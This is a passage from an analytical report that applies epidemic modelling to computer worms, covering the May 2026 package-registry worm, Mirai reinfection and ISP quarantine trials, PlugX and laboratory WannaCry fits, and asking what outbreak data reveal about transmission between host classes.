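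The best-documented secondary infection is at the AI company Mistral. Its *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) attributes the company's altered packages to an automated worm and reports that the investigation found an affected developer device. The first altered package appeared at 22:45 UTC, so the infection took less than three and a half hours to spread from TanStack's packages to Mistral's through that device.

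The three altered Mistral packages on npm were dead-end hosts, because a naming mistake stopped the malware in them from running. Wiz found that UiPath's 66 altered packages did not work either. Together these are 69 of the 172 packages, or 40 per cent. Treating all 172 as equally infectious would overestimate how far the wave could have spread from them.

It is less clear how the worm's operators altered Mistral's PyPI package. Mistral also attributes the altered release to the worm, but SafeDep found that the npm malware did not search for PyPI credentials in the usual place, and describes the source of the credentials used for the release as unknown. The malware could have found them elsewhere on an infected machine, or a person could have made the release with credentials stolen earlier.

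It is unclear whether the worm infected UiPath's packages or TeamPCP released them separately. Wiz noticed that the packages contained a newly disguised copy of the malware with a different campaign key, a label that identifies a batch of infections. A worm that only copies itself would normally keep the same key, so the change suggests a separate release. But UiPath's packages started the malware and failed in the same way as Mistral's, and Mistral attributes its infected packages to the worm.

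An advisory in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Opensearch-Project/Opensearch package* (2026) attributes the OpenSearch incident to an "external actor" who gained write access to the project's build systems. Project owners may describe an automated intrusion in the same words, although they suggest a person.

Security companies also describe the wave as a whole differently. Snyk calls TanStack the initial vector and says the worm widened the attack by spreading itself, whereas SafeDep writes of an attacker publishing in bulk across entire groups of packages. The speed of the wave doesn't show which description is right, because attackers with a store of stolen tokens can also automate releases.

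Subtracting TanStack's 42 packages leaves 130. Between three of these, Mistral's npm packages, and all 130 were secondary infections. Counted by project, the range is from one to about 24. We could infer little about a typical package even from the upper figure, because TanStack's main router package alone has about 12 million downloads a week.

### How long altered packages stayed available

Build systems can install a new release almost immediately. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) puts the first run of the malware on the company's build machines at 19:21 UTC. TanStack's first altered package had appeared at 19:20:39, less than a minute and a half earlier.

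An outside researcher reported the problem at about 19:50. The maintainers could not withdraw most of the packages themselves, because npm does not allow this for packages that others depend on. They could only mark the packages as unsafe and wait for npm's staff to remove them, which added hours. If installations arrive at a steady rate, removing the packages after half an hour instead of three hours would prevent five sixths of the infections.

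Even the quick discovery depended partly on luck. TanStack's maintainers noted that the malware had broken their automated tests, which made the attack easy to notice. They thought a more careful attacker could have gone undetected for hours longer.

Other projects published more exact times:

| | Usable from (UTC) | Usable until (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's npm packages | 11 May, 22:45 | 12 May, 01:53 | 3 hours 8 minutes |
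| Mistral's PyPI package | 12 May, about 00:05 | 12 May, about 03:00 | about 3 hours |
| OpenSearch's npm versions | 12 May, 00:29 | 12 May, 03:00 at the latest | at most 2½ hours |
| Grafana's overlooked credential | 11 May, 19:21 | 16 May, 19:33 | 5 days |

The Mistral times for npm come from an advisory in a database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Openwall's *Malicious Compromise of OpenSearch Pre-Release npm Packages* (2026) gives the latest removal time for OpenSearch. The more cautious advisory copied by Averlon recommends treating any computer that installed the affected versions before 10:00 UTC as fully compromised.

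SafeDep found that the malware could use stolen GitHub tokens to add files to other projects' code, so that it would run when a developer opened the project in certain programming tools. These files stay on a machine after its owner uninstalls the infected package. Code repositories are thus a sixth host class, and each has to be cleaned separately.

Packages can also become infected again. According to OpenSearch Project's *Security Advisory* (2026), the project had replaced its secrets and resolved the incident by 15 May. GitLab's database lists another advisory for the same package, which describes an attack through a hijacked maintainer account that researchers identified on 19 May. If that entry is correct, the package was clean for only a few days.

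### How long stolen tokens stayed usable

Malware infected Grafana, which makes monitoring software, on 11 May. The company replaced the credentials it thought the malware had stolen, but missed one. An attacker first used that credential at 07:21 on 14 May, 60 hours after the infection, and later copied all of the company's code repositories. On 15 May Grafana received a ransom demand, which it did not pay. It confirmed the breach the next day and cut off the known stolen credentials about two hours later.

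The token that Grafana failed to replace is one of the few stolen credentials whose delay and lifetime we know. It probably isn't typical, since Grafana discovered the mistake only because somebody used the token and demanded money. Tokens that nobody uses can stay valid much longer unnoticed, whereas Grafana replaced the others it knew about soon after the infection.

In the model, this branch of the worm's spread ended at Grafana because the stolen credential caused no further infection. The attacker changed some repositories, but Grafana reverted the changes, and the security company Mandiant found no tampering with production code delivered to users. Most of the damage to Grafana came after the worm had infected it.

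The malware's design also made revoking stolen tokens risky. On some developer machines it installed a program that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If the token had stopped working, the program tried to delete the user's files. The program shut itself down after 24 hours. Wiz therefore advised owners to remove it before revoking any tokens. Owners who follow this advice have to find the infected machine first, and the thieves can keep using the token in the meantime.

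Short-lived tokens give partial protection. They would have been useless to an attacker who came back after 60 hours, but they did not protect TanStack, because the malware immediately used its permission to publish. TanStack already used trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts releases from an approved build system, and the malicious releases went through it. This complicates the advice from GitHub (2026) that replacing long-lived credentials with trusted publishing is the best way to disrupt such attacks.

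### Breaking the loop

Several changes that GitHub made in 2026 reduce the number of machines an altered package infects (m in the matrix). Version 12 of npm no longer runs installation scripts unless the user approves them. Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes software updates, now waits until a release is three days old, except for security fixes. The altered Mistral and OpenSearch versions were gone within about three hours, so this delay would have been long enough to avoid them. The delay works only if somebody else finds the malware in that time, and it doesn't protect a developer who installs the newest version by hand.

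Another change, staged publishing, targets the spread from machine to package. GitHub introduced it in May, and it keeps a new version unavailable until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. A worm that steals a publishing token can then submit an altered package but not release it. The approval requirement would also apply in a case like TanStack's, where the build system had legitimate permission to publish. Maintainers have to switch on staged publishing themselves.

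Since the worm needs both steps, the effects of the two kinds of protection multiply. In the earlier example, the product of the two steps was 5. If new defaults prevent 60 per cent of infections from altered packages, it falls to 2. If half of the packages that stolen tokens give access to also use staged publishing, it falls to 1, the threshold. The second reduction will be smaller if the maintainers who turn on staged publishing are mostly those who already guarded their tokens well.

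## Removal: how fast each kind of host is cleaned and reinfected

Removal rates differ a lot between host classes. A registry can delete an altered package within hours, and the owner of a stolen token can revoke it in a minute, but nobody can act that fast on a hundred thousand cameras in other people's homes. The rates also depend on what defenders do, because the single removal rate γ in most models stands for several different actions.

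### Four actions and their effect on R0

*Cleaning* a host stops the malware running on it. Faster cleaning lowers R0, even if the cleaned hosts can catch the malware again. A single large clean-up reduces the number of infected hosts but leaves R0 unchanged. If R0 is 1.1 and most hosts are still clean, an outbreak that loses 90 per cent of its infected hosts returns to its old size after about 24 generations.

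*Ending vulnerability*, for example with a patch or a new password, reduces the number of hosts the malware can infect. If the owners of half the vulnerable cameras change their passwords, every entry in the cameras' row of K halves.

Cutting the connection to the operator changes R0 only if the malware needs the operator's server to spread. Mirai needed the server because of its loader, but Stuxnet could spread without one.

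Replacing an infected device has the same effect as cleaning it, since the old device goes out of use. Replacement ends the vulnerability only if the new device is safer.

Cleaning devices faster and removing their vulnerability can lower R0 by the same amount but leave very different numbers of devices infected. Suppose there are 100,000 vulnerable devices, R0 is 4 and malware can immediately reinfect a clean device. With full mixing, the outbreak levels off at 75,000 infected devices. If owners clean infected devices twice as fast, R0 falls to 2 and the outbreak levels off at 50,000. If half the owners instead remove the vulnerability, R0 also falls to 2, but only 50,000 devices can still catch the malware, and the outbreak levels off at half of those, or 25,000.

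### Restart and reinfection

After it started, Mirai deleted its own file and ran only in memory. Antonakakis and colleagues note that it therefore did not survive a restart.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, infected seven vulnerable devices in a laboratory with a captured copy of Mirai. Restarting the devices stopped the malware on all seven. They then left the devices connected to the internet. In three trials per device, malware reinfected six of the seven, after average times ranging from under two minutes for a router to 47 minutes for a storage unit. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it refused all logins for half an hour after a wrong password.

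Suppose an owner restarts a device once a week and Mirai reinfects it after an hour. The device is clean for one hour out of 168, or 0.6 per cent of the time. With a restart every day, it would be clean for 4.2 per cent of the time, so even daily restarts would hardly reduce the count of infected devices.

The restarts lower R0, because without them each infection would last until somebody replaced the device, but they leave it far above 1. If every vulnerable device follows the weekly pattern and the number of infections is steady, each infected device infects one other, on average, before its next restart. Only one in 168 of the vulnerable devices it finds is clean, so R0, the number it would infect in a completely clean population, is 168. Owners would have to restart all their devices about once an hour to bring R0 down to 1.

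This calculation assumes that every reinfection comes from another infected device. The one-hour reinfection time depends on how many infected devices are scanning, so it would double to two hours if half of them disappeared. If all the infected devices were restarted at the same moment, none would be left to scan, although an operator with a list of working logins could soon begin infecting devices again.

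### A trial of notices and quarantine

Çetin and colleagues also measured how quickly Mirai disappeared from real homes, working with a European internet provider that has several million customers. The provider could quarantine an infected customer's connection, leaving only 41 websites available and redirecting all other pages to a notice about the infection. Customers could usually end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form about what they had done about the infection. Otherwise they could ask the provider's staff to end it, or wait 30 days.

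Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, to an email with the same advice, or to a control group that heard nothing for 14 days. They also followed 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined with an older notice earlier that year, and customers of two other networks where nobody received notices. They counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if no sign of Mirai appeared in the following 21 days either.

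| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine, new notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Quarantine, older notice (not randomised) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Cheaper consumer brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

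Email made no detectable difference. Only half of the 16 customers interviewed from that group remembered receiving the message. Quarantine helped, with a gap of 18 percentage points over the control group, but the groups were small, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points.

Quarantine also stops a device from infecting others before it is cleaned, which the clean-up rate doesn't measure. The device can reach only 41 websites, so in the model it is removed when the quarantine begins, even if the owner takes another week to find it.

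The control group is a good test of the assumption that infected hosts have a constant chance of removal. Half of its infections were over after 66 hours. After 14 days, 26 per cent remained, whereas a constant removal rate would have left only 3 per cent. About 37 per cent of infections disappeared from the traffic data within an hour. Others either lasted for weeks or kept returning, but the researchers' counting rule did not distinguish between the two.

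The slow cases matter most for R0, which depends on the average infectious time. Suppose the 74 per cent of infections that ended within 14 days lasted two days on average, and the other 26 per cent lasted 60 days. (Both durations are invented.) The average is then 17 days. The slow cases contribute nine tenths of it, so speeding up only the quick cases would barely lower R0. If quarantine reduces the slow cases to 8 per cent of infections, the average falls to 6.6 days and R0 falls by about 60 per cent.

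Removal rates may also differ by type of device, which matters for a model with several host classes. About half of the cameras and video recorders were still infected after 14 days, compared with about a fifth of the routers and storage units. If this held generally, cameras would have larger entries in their column of K than routers that scan at the same speed. But the researchers could identify only 36 per cent of the devices, and the difference was not statistically significant.

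### Why so few customers caught Mirai again

Of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group, only five showed signs of Mirai in the following five months. This is hard to reconcile with the laboratory test, where reinfection took minutes.

Customers' actions may partly explain this. Of 60 interviewees who remembered reading a notice, 22 had disconnected a device, 22 had changed a password and 23 had reset a device. A disconnected camera can't be infected, and a new password removes the vulnerability that Mirai used. Some customers misunderstood the problem. About a third of those in quarantine said they had run anti-virus software on their computers, which can't clean a camera. These customers took longer to get rid of Mirai, but 90 per cent of them had done so after two weeks, the same share as among the others.

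None of this explains the control group, whose customers had received no advice. Most of their devices also disappeared from the data for at least three weeks. Some may have belonged to visitors, such as a storage unit that was infected with Mirai on a friend's network and then taken home. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations and found none satisfactory.

Customers rarely mentioned updating a device's software, and for many devices there is no update to install. According to Censys, the software on consumer devices usually comes as a single signed file, so only the manufacturer can fix a flaw in one of its parts. Once the manufacturer stops supporting the product, the owner can only replace it. Replacement is slow, and it doesn't always help because new products can contain old software. For example, the developers of Boa, a web server program, abandoned it in 2005, but chip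 makers' software kits still brought it into new devices. In July 2026, more than 500,000 hosts on the internet were running it.

### Infection lifetimes and rival botnets

Griffioen's study from early 2018 covers infected devices worldwide, and its findings on reinfection are less reassuring. Besides the honeypots, it used a telescope of about 65,000 unused addresses. Because of a weakness in Mirai's random number generator, the researchers could work out when each copy of the worm had started. All packets from the same copy also shared certain values, so the researchers could treat an infection as over when its packets stopped arriving.

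On average, 27,182 devices became infected each day and 26,757 became clean. Routers stayed infected for an average of 12 hours, apparently because they restart often. Devices that caught Mirai again did so after an average of 33 hours. A device that followed both averages would be infected for 12 hours out of every 45, or 27 per cent of the time, compared with more than 99 per cent in the weekly example. This is a rough guide because the 33 hours cover all types of device and because both times varied enormously, with a standard deviation of 89 hours for routers.

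In 88.5 per cent of new infections, the device had been infected before, whereas only 5 per cent of customers in the provider study had a relapse. These figures can both be right because the first counts infections and the second counts customers. Suppose that Mirai infects 90 devices once and ten devices 70 times each. Then 690 of the 790 infections, or 87 per cent, are repeats, although nine out of ten devices are never reinfected. Griffioen also found that a large share of devices stayed clean after an infection, probably because their owners had secured them. The results could differ partly because the provider study covers a single provider and the other covers the whole internet.

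At least 39 versions of Mirai were competing for these devices. The most widespread, Miori, appeared on about 75,000 of them and the original Mirai on about 62,000. When an infected device restarts and a rival version reinfects it before the old one does, the old version loses a host, but the number of infected devices stays the same. The removal rate of one version is therefore higher than that of the device class. A model fitted to Miori alone would overestimate how fast owners clean their devices.

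Usually the same version returned, after only 1.5 hours on average. The operators already had working logins, so they could log in again. Griffioen suspects that some operators watched for devices that dropped out and immediately reinfected them, but could not prove it from outside. Such reinfections would count as seeds.

The study reports an R0 of 1.0033 and calls it surprisingly low for such an aggressive worm. However, the number of infected devices was roughly steady, and new infections match removals whenever that number is steady, whatever the value of R0. In the weekly restart example, R0 is 168 but each infected device still leads to one new infection. The 1.0033 therefore describes the balance between new infections and removals in early 2018, and is not an R0 in the usual sense. If operators caused some of the new infections, as the study also concludes, the average infected device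 caused fewer than one new infection.

### Large falls in single networks

Between 21 September 2016 and 28 February 2017, the number of Mirai infections fell by about two thirds worldwide. Antonakakis and colleagues list the networks with the largest losses:

| Network | Fall in infected devices | Percentage fall | Remaining (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica Colombia | 38,589 | 98.5% | about 600 |
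| VNPT, Vietnam | 16,791 | 90.2% | about 1,800 |
| Claro, Latin America | 14,150 | 80.2% | about 3,500 |

They write that these falls suggest "potential action" by network operators. They inferred this from the size of the falls, since they had no record of what the three companies did. For the German router wave, however, the patch and its date are known.

The inference is reasonable, because customers acting independently are unlikely to clean 98.5 per cent of a network while other networks get worse. Infections at Telefónica de Argentina rose from about 100 to about 3,400 in the same period. But the three companies account for only about 30 per cent of the total fall in infections. Infections outside their networks still fell by roughly 60 per cent, so there was also a more general cause. Natural removal combined with rare reinfection could produce a large fall over five months even if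 no provider acted.

Even if the providers did act, we don't know what they did. They could have changed passwords remotely, replaced old routers, or blocked the worm's scanning traffic at the edge of their networks. If they blocked the traffic, the telescope would have recorded a fall even though the devices were still infected, much as Iran's infections disappeared from the Stuxnet server data in August 2010. A rival worm without Mirai's fingerprint could also have taken over some of the devices. We can't distinguish these explanations with a single count of scanning devices.

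### PlugX after its operators left

PlugX is a program for controlling other people's Windows computers remotely, and one version spreads on USB drives. According to The Record, the security company Sophos saw this version in Papua New Guinea and Ghana in January 2023 and later in Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. Its operators then lost control of the server address it contacts for instructions. The security company Sekoia bought that address for $7 and counted the connections to it.

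The PlugX worm remained active after its operators lost control of it. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) reports that 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses contacted the server each day, and more than 2.5 million in six months, from over 170 countries. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* describes the botnet as still active. Stuxnet stopped spreading on a date written into its code, but nothing similar seems to have happened with PlugX. Losing the server did not affect the worm's R0, because an infected computer needs only a USB drive to pass it on.

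The size of the outbreak is less certain. TechRadar's *Millions of devices still connect to this dangerous malware* treats each address as a device, but, as with Mirai, addresses can far outnumber devices. If 95,000 infected computers each changed address once a week, they would use about 2.5 million addresses in six months. The same total could arise if computers lost the infection after a week and new ones caught it. The counts fit both explanations, which imply very different removal rates.

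The daily figure is the better estimate, but it may well be too low, because several computers in an office can share one address and the count leaves out isolated computers, as it did for Stuxnet.

In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX from computers in the United States, with a court's permission. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* quotes a figure of about 4,258 computers and networks. The FBI gained access to the server that operators had used to control the computers, and through it made the malware delete itself, using a technique that French agencies had recently discovered.

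At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, and the FBI cleaned 4,258 computers. That could be anywhere from about 9 per cent of the infected computers to all of them. The share would be 9 per cent if each address belonged to a different computer, and 100 per cent if each computer had used ten or eleven addresses over those 16 months.

The operation cleaned computers but left them vulnerable, so the worm can return if somebody plugs in an infected drive. Its commands could not reach isolated computers or unplugged drives. A single clean-up does not change any entry in the matrix for computers and drives. Regular clean-ups would reduce the entries in the computers' column, but drives would stay infected for as long as before.

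### Removal by class

Reliable measurements exist for only a few of the host classes in these outbreaks. The entries for packages, credentials and industrial controllers are based on the cases in earlier sections.

| Host class | Who can act | Typical delay | Does the vulnerability end? | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and recorders | Owner; provider through quarantine | About half still infected after 14 days | Not after a restart; yes with a new password or if disconnected | Weak: one provider, few identified devices |
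| Home routers | Owner; provider through remote updates | 12 hours on average worldwide in early 2018 | Not after a restart; yes with a patch | Fair for infection times, weak for causes |
| Office computers (USB worms) | Owner; authorities through the control server | Unknown | Not through cleaning alone | Weak: counts of addresses |
| USB drives | Whoever uses the drive | Unknown | No | None |
| Industrial controllers | Plant engineers | Unknown | Not through cleaning alone | Analysis of Stuxnet's code only |
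| Exposed servers | Owner | Unknown | Only if the owner closes the open access | Operators' victim lists, no clean-up times |
| Published packages | Registry and maintainers | About 3 hours in May 2026 | Not while a stolen token still works | Good for a handful of packages |
| Stolen credentials | Owner or issuing service | 5 days in the one well-documented case | Yes, for that credential | One case, probably not typical |

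## What outbreak data can and cannot reveal about transmission between classes

Removal rates affect whole columns of the next-generation matrix K. To estimate the individual entries, we also need to know which hosts infected which, and we can learn little about that from counts of infected hosts.

With n host classes, K has n² entries. Once the mix of infected hosts has settled, counts give at most n numbers to estimate them from, which are the growth factor per generation and the shares of n − 1 classes (the last share follows from the others). Two classes therefore give two numbers for four entries, and the six classes of the package worms would give six numbers for 36. Counts alone don't give the growth factor per generation, because they show growth per hour or per day, and converting it requires the length of a generation.

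Epidemiologists face the same shortage. *Household epidemic models with varying infection response* (2010) describes a model with four parameters for infection in the wider population. Data on who had caught the disease by the end of the outbreak determine only two weighted sums of these parameters.

### Two outbreaks with the same counts

In this example, either no infection crosses between two classes or every infection does.

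| | No crossing: one host of class 1 | No crossing: one host of class 2 | Only crossing: one host of class 1 | Only crossing: one host of class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New infections in class 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| New infections in class 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

Suppose one outbreak spreads only within each of two classes of device and another spreads only between them, both with an R0 of 1.2. If each outbreak starts with 100 infected hosts per class, both produce 120 new infections per class in the next generation, then 144, then about 173. But if defenders block transmission between the classes, the first outbreak continues as before, while the second stops because its infected hosts can't infect anyone.

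Any mixture of transmission within and between classes also fits the counts. Suppose each host causes x infections in the other class and 1.2 − x in its own. Blocking transmission between classes leaves an R0 of 1.2 − x, so it ends the outbreak if x is above 0.2, which means that more than a sixth of infections cross between classes. To know whether a ban on USB drives would be enough, a plant owner needs to know whether the worm's share of crossing infections is above a sixth.

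We can't learn much about transmission between classes from the total number of infections each host causes. Bizzotto, Ball and Britton (2026) prove in *Bounds on R0 and final epidemic size* that R0 lies between the smallest and largest of these totals, even if we don't know which classes the new infections are in. In the example, every host causes 1.2 infections, so R0 must be exactly 1.2, but we still don't know how many of those infections cross between classes.

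When the totals differ, R0 is uncertain. If hosts of class 1 each cause 1.6 infections on average and hosts of class 2 each cause 3, R0 can be anywhere from 1.6 to 3. The range is narrower for many human diseases because contact is mutual. If a fifth of the population is in class 1, contact is mutual and the classes don't differ in any other way, R0 must be between 2.83 and 3. Malware rarely spreads through mutual contact. For example, an altered package infects the machines that install it, but most of those machines may hold no token that would let the worm alter a package in return.

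The range of possible outcomes can be wide even when contact is mutual. Bizzotto and colleagues applied their method to a Belgian survey that recorded how many people each participant met, but not how sociable those contacts were. They found a large range and concluded that data on whether sociable people mostly meet each other would narrow it.

### Evidence that can tell them apart

An uneven start would distinguish the two outbreaks immediately. If only class 1 has infected hosts at first, class 2 stays clean in the no-crossing outbreak, while the whole next generation is in class 2 in the only-crossing outbreak. Exact counts of two further generations would be enough to calculate all four entries, but real generations overlap, and the data are usually worst at the start of an outbreak. The server counts for Stuxnet began 13 months after the first known infection, and Mirai's operators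 probably caused most of the infections in its first ten minutes.

Infection lineages, which record the host that infected each new one, supply exactly the missing numbers. *Who is the infector?* (2018) derives the expected share of infections in one class that come from each of the others over a whole large outbreak. Early on, the link to K is simple. If a share p of new infections in class i comes from class j, then

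Kᵢⱼ = p × R0 × (class i's share of infected hosts)/(class j's share).

In the invented example at the start, R0 was 1.1 and each class had half of the infected hosts. If lineages show that 73 per cent of infections in class 2 came from class 1, the estimated entry for transmission from class 1 to class 2 is 0.73 × 1.1 = 0.8, which matches the true value. With a random sample of 100 infections in class 2, the estimate would usually be within 0.1 of that.

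Stuxnet's logs recorded which computer each infection came from, but not which computers were office machines and which were engineering machines. The logs included computer names, so an organisation with an old inventory might have been able to classify the computers in its own part of the record. Devices infected with Mirai reported each victim to the operators' server, and a seized server might contain the same kind of record if the operators kept it. For the package worms, the best-documented lineage is a single chain from TanStack through a developer's device to Mistral.

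We can also compare an outbreak before and after a route of infection opens or closes for one class. This requires separate counts for each class, and nothing else may change at the same time. The patch for German routers during the Mirai wave of November 2016 nearly allowed such a comparison. If the infected routers had been finding many cameras, new camera infections should have slowed as the routers dropped out. But the telescope counts were broken down by network rather than device type, and the operators could have redirected their scanning in the same weeks.

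Defenders can plant a marked credential, a key that works nowhere else, on a machine of one class. If somebody uses it, the defenders know which machine it came from. If they plant 300 of these keys on infected machines and nobody uses one, attackers probably use less than 1 per cent of the keys they steal. Researchers tried this in only one of these outbreaks, TeamTNT's, and nobody had used the planted keys when they published.

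Estimating transmission between classes takes less evidence for Mirai than for the others because Mirai scanned at random, so all infected devices drew their victims from the same pool. With two classes, this reduces the four unknown matrix entries to three independent numbers. The outbreak's growth and the mix of infected devices give two of them, but not the third, which is how many infections a camera causes compared with a router.

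The number of infections each type of device causes affects whether blocking transmission between types would stop an outbreak. Suppose R0 is 1.2 and half of the infected devices are cameras and half are routers. If cameras and routers each cause 1.2 infections, blocking transmission between the two types reduces R0 to 0.6. If cameras cause 2.2 and routers 0.2, it reduces R0 only to 1.1, and the outbreak continues among cameras. Researchers could measure this difference without lineage data, from how fast each type of device scans and how long it stays infected, but in Mirai's case they could identify the device in less than a third of the records.

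### Known and unknown entries

The only entries we know exactly are zeros, because analysts can see from code or a patch that transmission is impossible. In the table, "bounded" means the evidence limits a value without determining it.

| Outbreak | From → to | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Office → office computers | Unknown | Lineages without host classes |
| Stuxnet | Office → engineering computers, and back | Unknown | Limits per drive in the code, but no count of drives |
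| Stuxnet | Engineering → engineering computers | Unknown | As above |
| Stuxnet | Engineering computers → controllers | Unknown, probably zero at most sites | Target conditions in the code |
| Stuxnet | Controllers → anything | Measured: zero | Code |
| Mirai | Sum of the within-class entries (R0) | Bounded only by assumption | 1.1 to 16 if infections last between an hour and a week and double every 7.8 hours |
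| Mirai | Each entry for cameras and routers | Unknown | Too few identified devices |
| Mirai | Anything → patched German routers, through the patched flaw | Measured: zero | The patch |
| TeamTNT | Servers → servers | Unknown | Minimum count of victims, no lineages |
| TeamTNT | Servers → cloud accounts | Unknown, possibly zero | Planted keys that nobody used |
| Package worm, May 2026 | Packages → machines | Unknown | Downloads, but no count of infected machines |
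| Package worm, May 2026 | Machines → packages | Total bounded, average unknown | 3 to 130 secondary infections from an unknown number of machines |
| Package worm, May 2026 | The 69 packages that did not work → anything | Measured: zero | Code |

### WannaCry in a laboratory

Researchers have more control in a laboratory, where they can watch every machine. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) fits epidemic models to WannaCry, a 2017 worm that spread between Windows computers and encrypted their files for ransom. The data come from laboratory runs of the worm, not from the 2017 outbreak. The researchers ran it on 51 virtual machines (computers simulated in software) with no outside connection and recorded the traffic between them. Across 15 runs, they varied how many scans the worm ran in parallel and how long it waited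 between scans. Each run started with one infected machine and ended with five to ten.

They compared four models using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. In the simplest model, a cleaned machine can catch the worm again, while in the standard model it cannot. A third model adds a delay before a newly infected machine becomes infectious. In their own model, an infected machine can also become dormant, stopping its attacks for a while and then resuming them. They added this state because the gaps between one machine's attacks varied much more than they would if it attacked at a constant rate. The dormant-state model had the best score in 14 of the 15 runs, and the delay model had the best score in the other.

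These are the estimated rates for three of the runs, as means and standard deviations. The rates are per time step, and the length of a step differs between runs. The last row is a rough R0, the mean transmission rate divided by the mean removal rate.

| | 1 scan, 10-second wait | 8 scans, 20-second wait | 4 scans, half-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected machines | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Transmission | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.14 ± 0.10 | 0.45 ± 0.26 |
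| Removal | 0.08 ± 0.07 | 0.09 ± 0.09 | 0.66 ± 0.24 |
| Going dormant | 0.80 ± 0.15 | 0.80 ± 0.15 | 0.53 ± 0.28 |
| Resuming | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.29 |
| R0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Dormancy slows the outbreak in this model but does not change R0, because a dormant machine later resumes its attacks. At the rates for the first run in the table, infected machines would be dormant about 94 per cent of the time.

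R0 calculated this way is below 1 in six of the 15 runs, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that the worm could not spread in those runs. In the run with five infected machines, the estimates for going dormant and resuming have almost exactly the mean (0.5) and standard deviation (0.29) of a number picked at random between 0 and 1. The researchers therefore seem to have learned almost nothing about these two rates from the data. Chernikova and colleagues warn that the runs with more infections give more reliable estimates.

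They also found that the rates can be recovered from perfect counts if the number of machines is known. With the real counts, several sets of rates sometimes fitted about equally well, and in some runs the estimates for transmission and removal were correlated. *On parameter identifiability in network-based epidemic models* (2022) reports a similar problem in a network model with a single class, where quite different combinations of infection rate and number of contacts produce almost the same early growth and final size.

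All of this involved a single host class of 51 machines set up the same way. A second class would add three transmission rates to estimate from the same kind of curve.

### Models with several classes, and a model from 2026

Chernikova and colleagues describe two earlier models with several kinds of device as purely theoretical, with no fit to real malware. Hernández Guillén and Martín del Rey's model includes carriers, and Zhu, Yang and Ren's includes removable drives.

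Ghosh and Kumar (2026), in *Internet malware propagation*, do fit a newer model to data, but it has only one host class, and they leave differences between devices to future work. The model includes relapse, in which a cleaned or protected device becomes vulnerable again. They take most of the rates from earlier papers, but fit the transmission rate to infection counts from a dataset of Windows malware and let it change from week to week. The model fits the cumulative count well and the daily count less well towards the end. But a model whose transmission rate can change every week can fit almost any smooth curve, so the good fit is weak evidence for the rest of the model.

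The counts also may not describe an outbreak. *Deep learning based Sequential model for malware analysis* describes a collection whose name closely matches the dataset's. Researchers ran each of the collection's 7,107 pieces of malware separately on an isolated test system. If the counts come from that collection, they may reflect when people collected samples, not how many hosts were infected.

### When the matrix changes during the outbreak

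Fitting one model to a whole outbreak assumes that K changes only because the number of vulnerable hosts falls. Operators can break this assumption by adding a route of infection, as Mirai's operators did to reach routers. If a worm with two host classes gains a third, K grows from four entries to nine, and the earlier data contain no information about the five new entries. A model with a single transmission rate would show this change only as a sudden increase in how fast the worm spreads.

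Central infrastructure causes a different problem, because infections that operators cause directly can produce the same curve as spread from host to host. *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations* (2019) tested whether the curve can distinguish the two. A security analyst could determine for 18 malicious files whether they spread from machine to machine or from a central source. The fitted models identified all six files that spread between machines, but also put five of the 12 centrally distributed files in that group, so five of the 11 files in the group were misclassified. Two of those five also spread between machines to some extent, so this slightly understates the method's accuracy. However, the method only chose between two routes, whereas K requires a number for each route.

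Even good lineages are less informative when some hosts cause many more infections than others. Suppose researchers follow 100 infected hosts and find an average of 1.2 new infections per host. If the number per host follows a Poisson distribution, the true average is probably between 1.0 and 1.4. If one host in ten causes 12 infections and the others cause none, the range is roughly 0.5 to 1.9, and the researchers can't tell whether the outbreak can sustain itself. They would need to follow about eleven times as many hosts to match the precision of the Poisson case. Spread through stolen cloud keys is probably at least this uneven.

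### Do thresholds still rank interventions?

Modellers can reply that defenders need to know which measure lowers R0 most, not the value of every entry. A rough model may rank the measures correctly even if its numbers are wrong.

*Inferring R0 in emerging epidemics* (2016) shows that, in a model with several types of individual, the early growth rate determines R0 regardless of who infects whom, provided that infectiousness follows the same course over time in every type. That condition is reasonable for many diseases but a poor fit for worms that spread through software packages, because a registry removes a package within hours while a stolen token may work for days.

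But even an accurate R0 is not enough to rank the measures. This table shows R0 in the two example outbreaks after different measures:

| Measure | No crossing | Only crossing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cut all transmission by 20 per cent | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Clean class 1 twice as fast | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| Block the crossing | 1.2 | 0 |

The general cut works equally well against both outbreaks. The other two measures are useless against the outbreak with no crossing between classes, but both work better than the general cut against the one that spreads only by crossing. The modellers are therefore right about measures that affect all classes equally, such as slowing every scan. For measures aimed at one class or one crossing, the ranking depends on the entries that nobody has measured.

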